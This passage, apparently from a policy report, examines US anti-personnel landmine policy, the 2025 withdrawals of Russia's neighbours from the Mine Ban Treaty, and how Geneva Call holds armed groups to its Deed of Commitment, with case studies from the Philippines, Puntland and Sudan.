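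Congress had its clearest effect through the 1992 moratorium, which had the force of law. In 2010, 68 senators endorsed joining the treaty, one more than the two-thirds that ratification requires, but Obama never submitted it to the Senate. Some members of Congress also pushed against restrictions on mines. In September 2022, the senior Republicans on four committees demanded cost projections for Biden's policy and asked whether it would give Russia, China or North Korea any reason to join the ban.

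Campaigners can point to two occasions when protest came just before a policy change. *Undermining Norms*, a 2021 Just Security article by Bower and Naomi Egel, describes both. In 2009 the Obama administration decided to keep Bush's policy. After a public outcry, it began the fuller review that produced the 2014 limits. In April 2021 a Pentagon official indicated that Biden would keep Trump's policy, despite his campaign promise to reverse it. After another outcry, the administration announced a review, and the 2022 policy followed.

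In both cases the government was already sympathetic to the ban. The first Trump administration gave campaigners no such chance to influence its review. It conducted the review without disclosing it, finished in 2018, and announced the result in 2020.

### Did officials argue themselves into a ban?

Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* (2020) attributes the American shift to "rhetorical entrapment", in which a government's public justifications come to bind it. Campaigners and their allies in domestic politics criticize any gap between its words and its conduct. Bower argues that successive administrations made concessions to fend off this criticism, and that these led to a search for other weapons and to changes in doctrine and purchasing. In his account, the United States had in effect abandoned anti-personnel mines without joining the treaty.

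There is good evidence for parts of this. Under both Obama and Biden, the United States pledged not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside Korea to do what the treaty bans, a phrase from the treaty. According to Just Security, it has spent more than $2 billion on alternatives to landmines since the late 1990s. Until 2020, every new system in development required a soldier to set it off.

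The Korea exception fits Bower's argument less well. The United States maintains no minefields in Korea, and South Korea is responsible for those in and near the demilitarized zone. But in a war an American general would command South Korean troops, and if the United States had joined the treaty, their use of mines would put it in breach of the rule against assisting such use. American officials therefore borrowed the treaty's wording on assistance but also gave that rule as their reason for not joining. Bower could reply that the government had once defended its mines in general and later defended them only in Korea.

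The US stockpile shrank less than the country's policy suggested. The Pentagon reported just over 3 million usable anti-personnel mines in 2014, and officials still put the number at about 3 million in 2022, although Obama had promised to destroy any mines not required for the defence of South Korea. The number had fallen from 10.4 million in 2002, but much of the drop by 2010 was probably due to mines being reclassified. A 2010 Pentagon document lists 7.2 million mines outside the usable stock, most of them apparently awaiting destruction. Together with the 3.3 million usable mines, that makes about 10.5 million.

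The refusal to join is a different problem for the theory, which can explain it too easily. If every concession counts as entrapment and every refusal as an attempt to limit the damage, no American decision could count against the theory. A prediction is a better test, and Bower had made one. He expected Trump to leave Obama's policy alone because mines had become marginal in American training, purchasing and planning. He acknowledged in the 2021 article that the decision of January 2020 looked like a substantial reversal of that trend. He and Egel argued that the norm had nevertheless held in practice, since the United States had not used, bought or transferred any mines under the looser rules. That remained true for three more years.

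Glanville warns in *The limits of rhetorical entrapment in a post-truth age* that shaming and entrapment have limited use against states that can deflect the pressure. Trump's officials had little need to deflect it, because entrapment works on people who mind being shown to contradict themselves, and a new president has little reason to feel bound by what his predecessor said.

### Mines for Ukraine

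Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the first transfer of mines to Ukraine on 20 November 2024, and the Pentagon announced another on 2 December. Ukraine had asked for them. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russia was sending infantry ahead on foot to open the way for its vehicles, and that Ukraine needed something to stop them.

White House officials named three types. The first, ADAM, is an artillery shell that releases 36 mines up to about 18 kilometres away. Each mine throws out tripwires, and if someone disturbs one, the mine jumps into the air and explodes. It is meant to destroy itself after 4 or 48 hours, depending on the model. The second, Volcano, scatters mines from vehicles or helicopters, and the third, MOPMS, is a box that ejects them on a radio signal. The United States had made no anti-personnel mines since 1997, so any it sent were about 27 years old or older.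 They came from the stock that the Korea exception had helped to preserve.

Biden had once called Trump's stance on mines "reckless", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*. Biden's own policy banned all transfers, and officials said it was still in force. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that they described the shipments as a "limited exception". The exception was large because Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Washington had promised not to help anyone outside Korea break the treaty's rules, and it was now helping a member break them. A partner's membership was supposed to restrain the United States in joint operations, but Ukraine asked for the mines, and its membership restrained neither government.

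Congress's moratorium may no longer have applied by 2024, since the last extension that Landmine Monitor names ran to 2014. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that the Biden administration had kept sending mines despite the criticism, and she suggested that the transfers had encouraged other governments to leave the treaty. In early 2026, Abramson wrote that it was unclear whether Trump had continued the transfers.

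### The 2025 memo and the mines near Shiraz

On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo announcing that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy (Department of War, 2025). The memo ordered a review within 90 days and set interim rules until Hegseth signs a new policy. Under these rules, combatant commanders may approve non-persistent mines anywhere and inform Hegseth afterwards. The services may destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work.

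Hegseth defends mines much more frankly than most governments outside the ban do when they address the UN. He calls them a "force multiplier" that stops vehicles and soldiers on foot, steers the enemy into American fire and saves manpower. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association disagreed. He told the Washington Post that the United States faces no threat against which mines are useful on balance, in a report that the Daily Herald also ran as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

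The interim rules keep some of the older restraint. They prohibit persistent mines except for training deminers, and they require every activated mine, including those laid by hand, to destroy itself within 30 days. American policy on hand-laid mines is therefore still stricter than the CCW's mine protocol, which binds the United States.

The memo permits new production but does not order any. The Pentagon may have to decide soon, because it estimated in 2010 that the batteries in its existing mines would expire between 2014 and 2033. It will eventually have to replace the batteries, buy new mines or let the capability lapse, and its choice will be better evidence of American intentions than the wording of the memo.

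In March 2026, about a month into the American-Israeli war on Iran, photographs appeared showing mines scattered in a village near Shiraz, close to an Iranian missile site. Four munitions experts consulted by the Washington Post identified them as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines from the air-dropped Gator system. No other party to the war is known to have that system. Iranian state media reported at least one death, and the American military command for the region declined to comment.

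The photographs show no anti-personnel mines, the type the treaty bans, but Gator dispensers often carry them as well, 22 in one standard model. If the experts are right, the United States has scattered mines from the air for the first time since 1991, but whether it has also resumed using anti-personnel mines is unknown.

The army is also modernising how it lays mines. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports a trial of an autonomous version of the Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. Volcano can carry anti-personnel mines or only anti-vehicle ones, so the trial alone is not a sign that the army wants the banned type back.

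### How long each restraint lasted

*The work of the Mine Ban Treaty is unfinished* (2024), published by CNA, a research organisation that advises the American military, attributes the reversal of 2020 to the lack of a signed treaty, which let Trump undo decades of progress "with the stroke of a pen". The transfers to Ukraine show a worse problem, because Biden made an exception to his own policy while it was still in force. An American president can waive or reverse such a policy without a vote or the six months' notice that a treaty member must give before withdrawing. Ukraine's use of mines shows that membership does not guarantee compliance either, but Ukraine at least had to answer to the other members for a breach of law.

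Some American restraints lasted much longer than others. The halt to exports, which began as an act of Congress, lasted 32 years under six presidents. The limits on persistent mines, for which the military had a substitute, are still in place after 30 years. The limits on non-persistent mines rested on presidential policy alone and covered a weapon that some officers still wanted. They lasted less than six years the first time, under Obama and Trump, and less than four the second, under Biden and Trump.

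Obama and Biden could have made their policies harder to reverse by destroying the usable stock of 3 million mines. Biden would then have had none to send to Ukraine, and Hegseth would have had to find money and a manufacturer for new mines before commanders could use any.

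## Why members left the ban when a neighbour stayed outside

Within eight weeks in the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Abramson counts these as the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five states have a land border with Russia, which never joined. Russia's conduct led them to leave, although supporters of the ban had hoped that members would influence the conduct of states outside it.

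### Dates, reasons and plans

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the ban on 18 March 2025. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced on 1 April that his country would leave too. Each government then gave formal notice (dates in Human Rights Watch, 2025) and left six months later.

| State | Notice | Left the treaty | Plans since |
|---|---|---|---|
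| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Anti-personnel mines in its border defences, in wartime only |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | The same, plus a factory for anti-tank mines, due in 2028 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | The same, plus production of anti-personnel mines with Finland |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million anti-personnel mines, with production from 2028 |
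| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Reportedly more than ten million anti-personnel mines |

A departing state must explain its reasons in full to the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief for a defence think tank in Tallinn, reports that all five departing states linked their decision to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia's notice referred to "exceptional circumstances". The five also promised to keep obeying the rest of international humanitarian law.

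Finland and Poland have no old stock of mines left. Finland finished destroying its million mines in 2015, and Poland destroyed more than a million by 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Finland now wants to buy a million new ones from Finnish companies for about €100 million, as Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports. Some would be set off by a tripwire and mounted above the ground, for instance on a tree, while others would explode underfoot. About half a dozen Finnish firms could make them, but in October 2026 the army was still asking whether they were interested and had signed no contract.

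Finland has left the ban, but the end of the mine trade still constrains it. Few foreign suppliers exist because most of Finland's partners remain members, which is partly why it is buying its mines at home. The lack of suppliers did not stop Finland from leaving, but it will probably mean that the army has no anti-personnel mines for at least two years after the withdrawal. A small trade among former members may follow. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, told Demokraatti that Poland and the Baltic states might be interested in Finnish production.

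Poland's plans are larger and less certain. Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają*, an interview with the head of the mine manufacturer BELMA, says that the Polish Armaments Agency was to consult companies about buying more than ten million mines, around ten times the stock Poland destroyed. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) gives only "millions" for Poland and Finland together. Polish engineers have already designed several models, including one that jumps into the air before it explodes, according to Spider's Web's *Tym Polska chce zatrzymać wrogich żołnierzy* (2026). Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines* says that Prime Minister Donald Tusk wants to be able to mine the eastern border within 48 hours of a threat.

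Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland in early 2026 (Brussels Signal, 2025), but that date looks optimistic given Finland's own timetable. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) covers only anti-tank mines, which Latvia could have made without leaving the treaty.

None of the five states that left the ban appears on the Monitor's 2026 list of states that used mines. The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus, but they plan to add anti-personnel mines only if fighting starts. Finland also says it will not lay live mines in peacetime. These governments have abandoned the ban on having mines but, for now, still follow a narrower rule against laying them.

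### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine, a member since 2005, announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Under the treaty, a member at war cannot leave until the war ends, so the withdrawal would have taken effect only when Ukraine needed it least. On 21 July, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead.

The treaty has no provision on suspension, so Ukraine has to rely on the general law of treaties. Its foreign ministry argued that the present circumstances "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined. Delval and Rogers read this as an appeal to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The International Court of Justice treats the article as customary law, so any state can invoke it, but the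 conditions are strict. The change must have been unforeseen and must radically transform what the treaty still requires of the state.

Ukraine's duty to refrain from using mines, even in war, has not changed since 2005. Its lawyers could say that nobody then expected a permanent member of the Security Council to try to conquer its neighbour. That may be true, but the treaty's drafters plainly foresaw that members might be at war and want to leave, because they wrote a clause about it. Delval and Rogers find Ukraine's argument difficult to sustain. In UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), the Monitor's side added that the treaty's words "under any circumstances" come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they already had a settled meaning.

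Several members have objected formally. The Swiss government decided to do so on 15 October 2025, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. A lawsuit would be harder because a member that had suffered no harm from Ukrainian mines would first have to persuade a court that each member owes compliance with the ban to all the others.

There is good evidence that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines, but poor evidence of how many. UN News (2025) reports signs of new use in 2024 and 2025, including devices apparently dropped by drones. Human Rights Watch adds that some Ukrainian-made mines appear to be meant for drones to lay. Delval and Rogers call Ukraine's use "intensive" but give no figures. Ukraine's suspension of the ban is also evidence of use, since a government has little reason to suspend a ban it is keeping. Ukraine also broke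 the treaty by accepting American mines, whether or not it used them.

### What changed between 2012 and 2025

Russia's absence from the ban can't on its own explain why the five left in 2025, because Russia was already outside when each of them joined, from Lithuania in 2003 to Finland and Poland in 2012. An obvious possible explanation is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which made an attack on its other neighbours easier to imagine and provided new evidence of what mines do in a large war. Mikkonen says Finland left partly because of what it learned from Ukrainians about types of mine and their effects on the fighting.

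The timing fits Stohl's suggestion that the American transfers to Ukraine encouraged the exits, because the four defence ministers recommended withdrawal four months after the United States announced the first transfer. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) also says the transfers weakened the stigma against landmines.

A weaker stigma doesn't explain well why only Russia's neighbours left, since it should have affected members everywhere. At the start of 2025 eight members had a land border with Russia. Five have withdrawn and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, which leaves Norway and Russia's ally Belarus. None of the 150 or so other members has left. The American transfers may still have made leaving easier for governments that already wanted to, since the United States could hardly criticise them for wanting a weapon it was supplying.

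Domestic politics probably mattered more for the timing than for the decision. The Swedish study of Finland's reversal treats political shifts as a secondary cause. Five countries with different parties in power reached the same decision within months, so any one party or election is unlikely to explain it. They also moved together, so no government had to face the criticism alone. Arms makers stood to gain, and BELMA's chief executive welcomed Poland's exit, but he did so after the decision, which is weak evidence that industry caused it.

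### The argument against a ban that binds one side

The governments' military case rests on the war in Ukraine. Delval and Rogers credit mines with much the same battlefield effects as Hegseth does, and add that they frighten attacking soldiers. In 2022 Ukrainian forces retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in a surprise offensive. Russia then built a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long, with dense minefields, which helped blunt Ukraine's 2023 offensive. A small country facing a much larger army would want a similar obstacle, but the treaty forbids it to use the mines even if its enemy has not signed. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* (2026) raises the broader question of whether existing norms are adequate when a key player systematically violates the rules.

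The military case for leaving depends on how much anti-personnel mines add to a minefield. Delval and Rogers say that their tactical discussion covers landmines of every type, including the anti-vehicle mines that members may keep. Russia's defensive line against the 2023 offensive shows what mixed minefields can do, but not how much the anti-personnel mines added. They presumably added something, because soldiers on foot can lift anti-tank mines if nothing stops them, and Russia often attacks on foot.

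The five governments fear an invasion by a stronger army, and this probably bothers them more than the one-sidedness of the ban. They would probably still want their mines if Russia signed the ban but kept its army, since an Estonian minefield would hinder Russian infantry just as much. The longest part of Poland's eastern frontier is with Belarus and Ukraine, both still members of the treaty, and Poland plans to be able to mine the Belarusian border too.

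The exit clause gave them a further reason to leave early. They had seen that Ukraine could not leave during its war, so they left "while they still had the opportunity to do so lawfully", as Delval and Rogers put it. The clause was meant to keep states in the ban during a war, but it encouraged those that feared one to leave beforehand. A looser rule might have kept them in longer, though perhaps not by much. Finland will need about three years from giving notice of withdrawal to its first production run, so a government that waited for war to start would have had no mines to lay.

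The campaign replies that civilians bear the harm. Civilians made up 90% of the recorded casualties of mines and other explosive remnants in 2024, and people in Finland and Poland still ask the authorities to clear munitions left over from the Second World War. Stohl thinks the withdrawals are "highly unlikely" to give the departing states a significant military advantage. Like the campaign, the ICRC has expressed deep concern. Its 1996 study concluded that the limited military value of anti-personnel mines did not justify the harm they did. More fundamentally, the ICRC holds that humanitarian rules cannot depend on the enemy's compliance, the same position it took on Common Article 3.

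Mikkonen answers that Finland will know where its mines are and will clear them afterwards. This is believable for an army that lays mines by hand on its own soil and holds its ground, but less so if the front moves back and forth or the people who mapped the mines are dead. The ICRC's principle is a sound rule for judging conduct, but it offers little to a defence minister who thinks that following it may mean losing territory.

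Other members have criticised the withdrawals rather mildly. According to Human Rights Watch, at least 22 expressed concern. That is about one in seven of the remaining members. Canada, where states signed the treaty, regretted the decisions but blamed them on Russia. It also leads the NATO force in Latvia, where the treaty still bars its soldiers from helping the Latvians lay anti-personnel mines.

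### Who joined and who stayed

Three states joined while the five were leaving. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), the Marshall Islands ratified on 12 March 2025, the last original signatory to do so, and Tonga joined on 25 June, two days before the Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal. The Marshall Islands have no army and Tonga has no land border, so neither gave up a weapon it was likely to use.

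Lebanon, which joined in May 2026, is a better test. Both of its land neighbours, Israel and Syria, are outside the ban, and it had fought a war with Israel as recently as 2024. A government that insisted on reciprocity would have stayed out. But Lebanon's army could not expect to stop Israel's with minefields, and the country has spent decades clearing mines that others laid, so it probably gave up little by joining and could expect help with clearance.

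Norway is the strongest evidence that the norm can keep a threatened member in the treaty. Like the five members that left, it belongs to NATO and borders Russia, but it stayed. However, its border with Russia is under 200 kilometres long and lies in the remote Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Norway also hosted the talks that produced the treaty. It had less use for mines than Finland and more reputation to lose, and we can't tell from one case which of these mattered more.

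Thailand and Cambodia both stayed in the treaty after their border fighting of July 2025, and Cambodia has reaffirmed its commitment. The ban binds the states on both sides of their border, unlike on Finland's border with Russia.

The five states kept an unconditional ban for between 13 and 22 years while neighbouring Russia rejected it, which counts against the view that states follow such rules only when their rivals do too. They most likely kept it because they did not expect to fight Russia and so gave up little. Once they did expect it, most of the members in that position left or tried to. A norm without reciprocity can evidently last a long time among states that feel safe, but the members most likely to need the weapon are also the most likely to leave, and they may do so years before anyone attacks them.

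## How an armed group signs a Deed of Commitment and is held to it

Armed groups cannot join the Mine Ban Treaty, but since 2000 they have been able to sign a separate pledge, the Deed of Commitment, with Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that grew out of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The ten-clause deed copies the treaty's main prohibitions, and the group also agrees in advance to let outsiders inspect the areas it controls. The deed has no withdrawal clause, but no court enforces it. If a group breaks its pledge, the only penalty in the text is publicity.

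### From first contact to signature

According to Bongard and Somer, Geneva Call looks for groups that are organised, have mainly political aims and operate outside effective state control. These include rebel movements and unrecognised authorities that govern territory, but not ordinary criminal gangs. In its progress report for 2000 to 2007, Geneva Call said priority should go to groups that were using, making or holding mines, or that controlled mined land. Armed groups were still using anti-personnel mines in 13 countries, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' 2025 report.

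Geneva Call usually involves a national campaign against landmines or another local organisation when it approaches an armed group. By October 2007 it had engaged about 60 groups in 17 countries. Of these, 34 had signed the deed and nine more had promised to ban or limit mines without signing it. The talks are slow, partly because Geneva Call has to work out whether the people it is talking to can give orders to the fighters. In the Casamance separatist movement in Senegal, for example, military commanders act independently of the political leaders, so a politician's signature might not bind anyone who has mines. Since 2002 Geneva Call has more systematically brought military commanders into the talks, explained the technical terms to them and translated the deed into the group's language.

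The group's leaders sign the deed, and Geneva Call and the government of the Canton of Geneva countersign it. The pledge takes effect once the canton receives the document, which it keeps. Groups usually sign in the Alabama Room of Geneva's city hall, where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. When a Burundian rebel movement signed there in December 2003, Burundi's ambassador to Switzerland attended. Groups can also sign elsewhere. The leader of Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia, signed in Eldoret, Kenya, where Somali factions were holding peace talks.

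### Which devices the deed covers

Geneva Call's deed bans devices that explode "by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This covers factory-made anti-personnel mines, improvised mines and booby traps that their victims set off, and anti-vehicle mines that a person's weight can trigger. Unlike the Mine Ban Treaty's definition, the deed's depends on what actually makes a device explode rather than what its designer meant it to do.

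A group can keep its pledge and still attack army convoys with roadside bombs, because the deed, like the treaty, does not cover bombs that a fighter sets off on command or anti-vehicle mines that only a vehicle can set off. In June 2006 the militia of one Somali signatory reportedly laid 38 anti-vehicle mines around the airstrip at Jowhar, and Geneva Call did not count this as a breach. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which signed in 2006, admits to using mines that its fighters detonate on command.

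For the devices it covers, the deed's ban is as complete as the treaty's, and it is stricter in one respect because a signatory may not keep even a few mines to train deminers. But the deed sets no deadline for destroying stocks or clearing land, so it is hard to say when a slow signatory is in breach.

### Orders and reports

A signatory must issue orders to its commanders and fighters, train them and punish those who disobey. By October 2007, 19 of the 34 signatories had said they had issued orders or informed their members about the ban. Nine had said they had set punishments, such as demotion, expulsion or imprisonment. Four, all of which governed territory, had adopted decrees, policies or laws on mine clearance. These figures come from the groups themselves, and written orders may not reach fighters in remote camps.

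The group must also report to Geneva Call on how it is carrying out the pledge. The deed sets no format or timetable, but in 2004 Geneva Call drew up a form modelled on the treaty's annual reports. The form covers the number and types of mines in stock, possible violations, orders, and progress with clearance. Bongard and Somer calculate that 38 of 41 signatories (93%) had met their reporting duty by February 2012, while 99% of treaty members had filed their first report.

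This comparison favours the armed groups, because a letter, a phone call or a speech at a meeting could count as a report. By October 2007, 29 signatories had reported in some way, but only 14 had filled in the form. The newest signatories had not yet received it, and some others knew too little about their own arsenals to answer, with mines scattered among camps, caches and private houses. Treaty members' reports are public, but by early 2012 Geneva Call had published only summaries of what the groups told it.

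### Inspections and the penalty for a breach

Geneva Call compares the groups' reports with information from demining charities, UN agencies, local organisations, journalists and governments. In 2005 it gave mine-safety training to more than 100 civilian ceasefire monitors in the southern Philippines. Outside sources have helped settle several accusations, but some withhold details for fear of losing access or endangering their staff. Local news reports often leave out how a device went off, which is needed to tell whether the deed covers it.

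By February 2012, Geneva Call had also made periodic visits to 29 of the 41 signatories, mostly to train fighters or watch them destroy mines. No signatory had ever refused a delegation. Of the remaining 12, seven dissolved soon after signing, and governments blocked access to the other five.

If an accusation is serious and the outside evidence is inconclusive, Geneva Call can send a verification mission. It does not need further consent from the group, which agreed to such missions when it signed, but in practice Geneva Call does need the cooperation of the government whose territory it wants to enter. It had sent three missions by 2012. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a majority of members must vote for a compulsory fact-finding mission, and they had not sent any by then.

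The mission presents its findings to the group, recommends corrections and then publishes the results. If the group is responsible for a violation and refuses to change, Geneva Call can denounce it publicly as a last resort. Some signatories have proposed harsher penalties at their joint meetings, including condemnation by the other signatories and exclusion from the deed. Publicity can deter only a group that cares what outsiders think of it. Geneva Call also has a reason to use publicity sparingly, because it needs the group's goodwill for its next visit.

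### Why groups sign

Some groups sign because mines kill the people they claim to fight for. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim rebel movement in the southern Philippines, had used anti-personnel mines to defend its camps. In an interview reproduced in Hickey and Schladt's case study for the ICRC, its leader, Murad Ebrahim, said that "if we continued to use landmines, our people suffer". Some of his commanders had seen no need to sign. The MILF also considers mines contrary to Islam, according to a statement by Philippine campaigners.

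Reputation matters too. Murad said that a 2001 agreement with the government, which included a promise not to use anti-personnel mines, gave the MILF "the image of having respect for international law". A signing ceremony in the room where the first Geneva Convention was adopted presumably also appeals to leaders who hope other countries will one day recognise them. Bongard and Somer argue that groups may not feel bound by rules they had no part in making, and that signing their own pledge gives them a sense of ownership.

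The most practical benefit of signing is help with clearing mines. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A) signed in 2001, which helped release money for demining because many donors would fund it only if the group banned mines. In Western Sahara, no international humanitarian demining was under way when the Polisario Front, the territory's independence movement, signed in November 2005. A British organisation began a survey and bomb disposal project there within months.

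Armed groups do not always get help with clearing mines or destroying stockpiles, because many donors who support talks with these groups are reluctant to pay for such work in areas the groups control. One Somali faction declared its mines and asked for help to destroy them, but the Islamic Courts Union, a rival force, took the stock in June 2006. A group in western Myanmar reported that Bangladeshi forces had seized 58 of its 85 mines before anyone could destroy them, though Bangladesh denied this.

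### Why some governments object

Türkiye opposed any contact with the PKK, arguing that it would legitimize a group Türkiye regards as terrorist. It also holds that nobody should engage an armed group without the consent of the state concerned. According to Geneva Call, most members of the Mine Ban Treaty disagree. India did not object in principle but considered its rebellions an internal matter. It refused visas to Geneva Call's staff but let a local partner meet the groups. Colombia supported talks with the National Liberation Army (ELN), one of its two main guerrilla movements, but discouraged Geneva Call from meeting the other, the FARC, in Colombia.

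The deed's sixth clause, which provides that signing does not affect a group's legal status, is meant to address the worry about legitimacy. Geneva Call took this provision from Common Article 3. It addresses the legal problem better than the political one, because a government may still resent a ceremony that presents its enemy as a responsible party to the conflict.

The law is not entirely settled either. The ICRC's *Geneva Call, Puntland State of Somalia*, a teaching case on Puntland's deed, has students consider whether the pledge creates an international obligation and, if so, towards whom, and whether the canton's signature could amount to Swiss recognition of the group. The sixth clause makes recognition hard to argue but does not settle whether the deed is binding in international law.

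Some governments have found these pledges useful. Sudan ratified the Mine Ban Treaty in 2003, two years after the SPLM/A signed the deed. Martin Barber, a former head of the UN Mine Action Service, said that senior Sudanese officials would not have felt able to ratify without the rebels' commitment. Like the Baltic states, Sudan's government was reluctant to give up mines if its enemy kept them, but in Sudan the enemy had pledged to give them up too. In Iraq, two Kurdish parties that had signed the deed later entered the national government and encouraged it to join the treaty, which it did in 2007.

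### How many have signed

Most of the early growth came from Somalia, where 16 factions and local authorities signed in November 2002 alone.

| By | Total signatories | Groups that had joined since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 2 | The MILF and a smaller Philippine group |
| End of 2001 | 3 | The SPLM/A |
| End of 2002 | 21 | Two Kurdish authorities in Iraq and 16 Somali signatories |
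| End of 2003 | 26 | Groups from Myanmar, the Philippines, India and Burundi |
| October 2007 | 34 | The Polisario Front, the PKK and six others |
| February 2012 | 41 | Seven more, including at least one from Iran |

The total overstates how many active groups the deed restrains. By February 2012, 19 of the 41 signatories had dissolved, given up armed struggle or become part of a state's authorities. According to Geneva Call's *About us* page, more than 60 of the more than 120 groups it had engaged had signed at least one of its deeds by January 2019. That figure includes groups that signed only newer deeds on subjects such as child soldiers and sexual violence, so it is not a count of pledges on mines.

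The signatories had destroyed more than 20,000 stored anti-personnel mines by February 2012. Most of these probably belonged to the Polisario Front, which destroyed 3,172 in its first year as a signatory, according to Geneva Call (2006). It disposed of its last 2,485 in January 2019, bringing its total to 20,493. The Polisario Front's destruction of its mines is some of the strongest evidence in the record, but the other signatories have destroyed far fewer, and in 2007 several could not or would not account for the mines they had declared.

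By 2012 Geneva Call had asked six signatories to explain alleged breaches. All six replied, four of them after an internal investigation. Geneva Call found conclusive evidence of a breach in only one case, that of the MILF.

### The MILF and the string-pulled bombs

The MILF pledged to give up mines in March 2000, as its war with the government intensified. The Philippine army then attributed ten mine incidents in 2000 and 2001 to the group. The MILF suggested that unexploded army bombs might have caused them and called for an independent investigation. The defence ministry delayed the investigation for more than a year on security grounds.

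A team led by a retired Indian general, Dipankar Banerjee, finally arrived in April 2002. The ministry did not clear its foreign members in time, so only the Filipino members could travel to Mindanao, the southern island where the MILF was based, and the technical experts never saw the sites. The MILF nevertheless admitted planting home-made bombs around its camps. Its fighters set these off by pulling a string, and the MILF believed that the deed allowed them as command-detonated weapons.

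Geneva Call disagreed, because once the fighters left, anyone who stumbled on the string could set off the bomb. Some of the strings had also served as tripwires in areas where the MILF said it had warned civilians. The group agreed to stop using such devices and renewed its pledge in writing, which is probably why a surviving copy of its deed is dated 7 April 2002. The breach seems to have come partly from a misunderstanding of the text, but fighters still went on planting victim-activated bombs after their leaders had renounced them.

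Fighting resumed in 2008 after the Supreme Court struck down a deal that would have given the MILF control over more than 700 areas. The army and police again accused the group of laying anti-personnel mines. Geneva Call passed the details to the MILF, which denied some incidents and said it had used permitted devices in others. Most civilians had fled, so there were few independent witnesses.

Both sides agreed to a second mission, but the government did not give final clearance until a truce in July 2009, and the team travelled in November. It had to establish whether anyone had used anti-personnel mines, whether the MILF had done so, and, if it had, whether its commanders knew or should have known. Ceasefire representatives from both sides accompanied the team as it examined devices and interviewed witnesses.

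The team concluded that someone had used anti-personnel mines in two incidents and probably in a third. Several armed forces had been active in the area, and the team could not establish who was responsible, though it thought forces associated with the MILF were likely involved in one incident. The MILF had hoped to be cleared, and a Philippine foreign affairs official, Jesus Domingo, remarked that the army "would have liked more definitive conclusions".

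The MILF then drafted General Order No. 3 and used it to teach its fighters about the ban, and Geneva Call helped to spread it through the ranks. Domingo called this "a real earnest effort". But it came roughly a decade after the first pledge, which had required orders and training from the start. Even a fairly cooperative group can take years after its leader signs to give its fighters instructions they understand.

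### Puntland and the missing delivery

Puntland signed the Deed in November 2002 and two years later disclosed that it had 48 anti-personnel mines in storage. In November 2006 the UN group monitoring the arms embargo on Somalia reported that Ethiopia, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, had supplied Puntland with 180 anti-personnel mines and 340 mines of unspecified type. Both governments denied it. Geneva Call asked the UN monitors for their evidence but received no reply.

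A Geneva Call team inspected weapons stores at military camps in Garowe and Galkayo in July 2007. It found the 48 declared mines, 12 anti-vehicle mines and a large quantity of dangerous old ammunition. It found no sign of the alleged delivery and concluded that there was no evidence of a breach. The British charity MAG helped to destroy the 48 mines in July 2008, almost four years after Puntland had declared them. Poor security and a lack of donor interest had caused the delay.

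The inspection was unusually open for an armed authority, and no comparable mission went to Ethiopia. But it came eight months after the UN report was published, and anti-personnel mines are small and easy to move. MAG and Puntland's mine action centre later destroyed another 460 anti-personnel mines, so the region had held many more than the 48. The additional mines may have been old stock found when the authorities made an inventory, and they do not prove that Ethiopia delivered any. Still, their discovery shows that a visit to a few camps establishes little even if it finds nothing wrong.

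### The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army

The SPLM/A, which fought Sudan's government for control of the south, signed the deed in October 2001. Geneva Call lists it among the groups that had used mines, or allegedly had, before signing, but gives no date for its last use. If it had stopped using mines before it signed, the pledge did not make it stop. The movement was involved in mine clearance before 2001, so its leaders had at least started to treat mines as a problem.

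Sudan's government accused the SPLM/A of laying new mines in 2002 and 2003. Nobody verified the accusations independently. A government representative withdrew them in 2004 and insisted that the SPLM/A had not used mines since signing. This is weaker evidence than an enemy's retraction would normally be, because the two sides were close to a peace agreement, which they concluded in January 2005, and the government had reasons to be conciliatory.

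The SPLM/A's leaders said they had found no violations but conceded that some fighters might have used a few mines because they had not heard of the ban. Others still considered mines legitimate for self-defence. The leadership asked Geneva Call to run workshops for its troops, but the movement also restricted deminers' access to minefields on the front line. The evidence is consistent with leaders who had turned against mines and were trying to persuade their commanders to do the same, but it does not show how much of that change was due to the deed.

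### Who checks Geneva Call's findings

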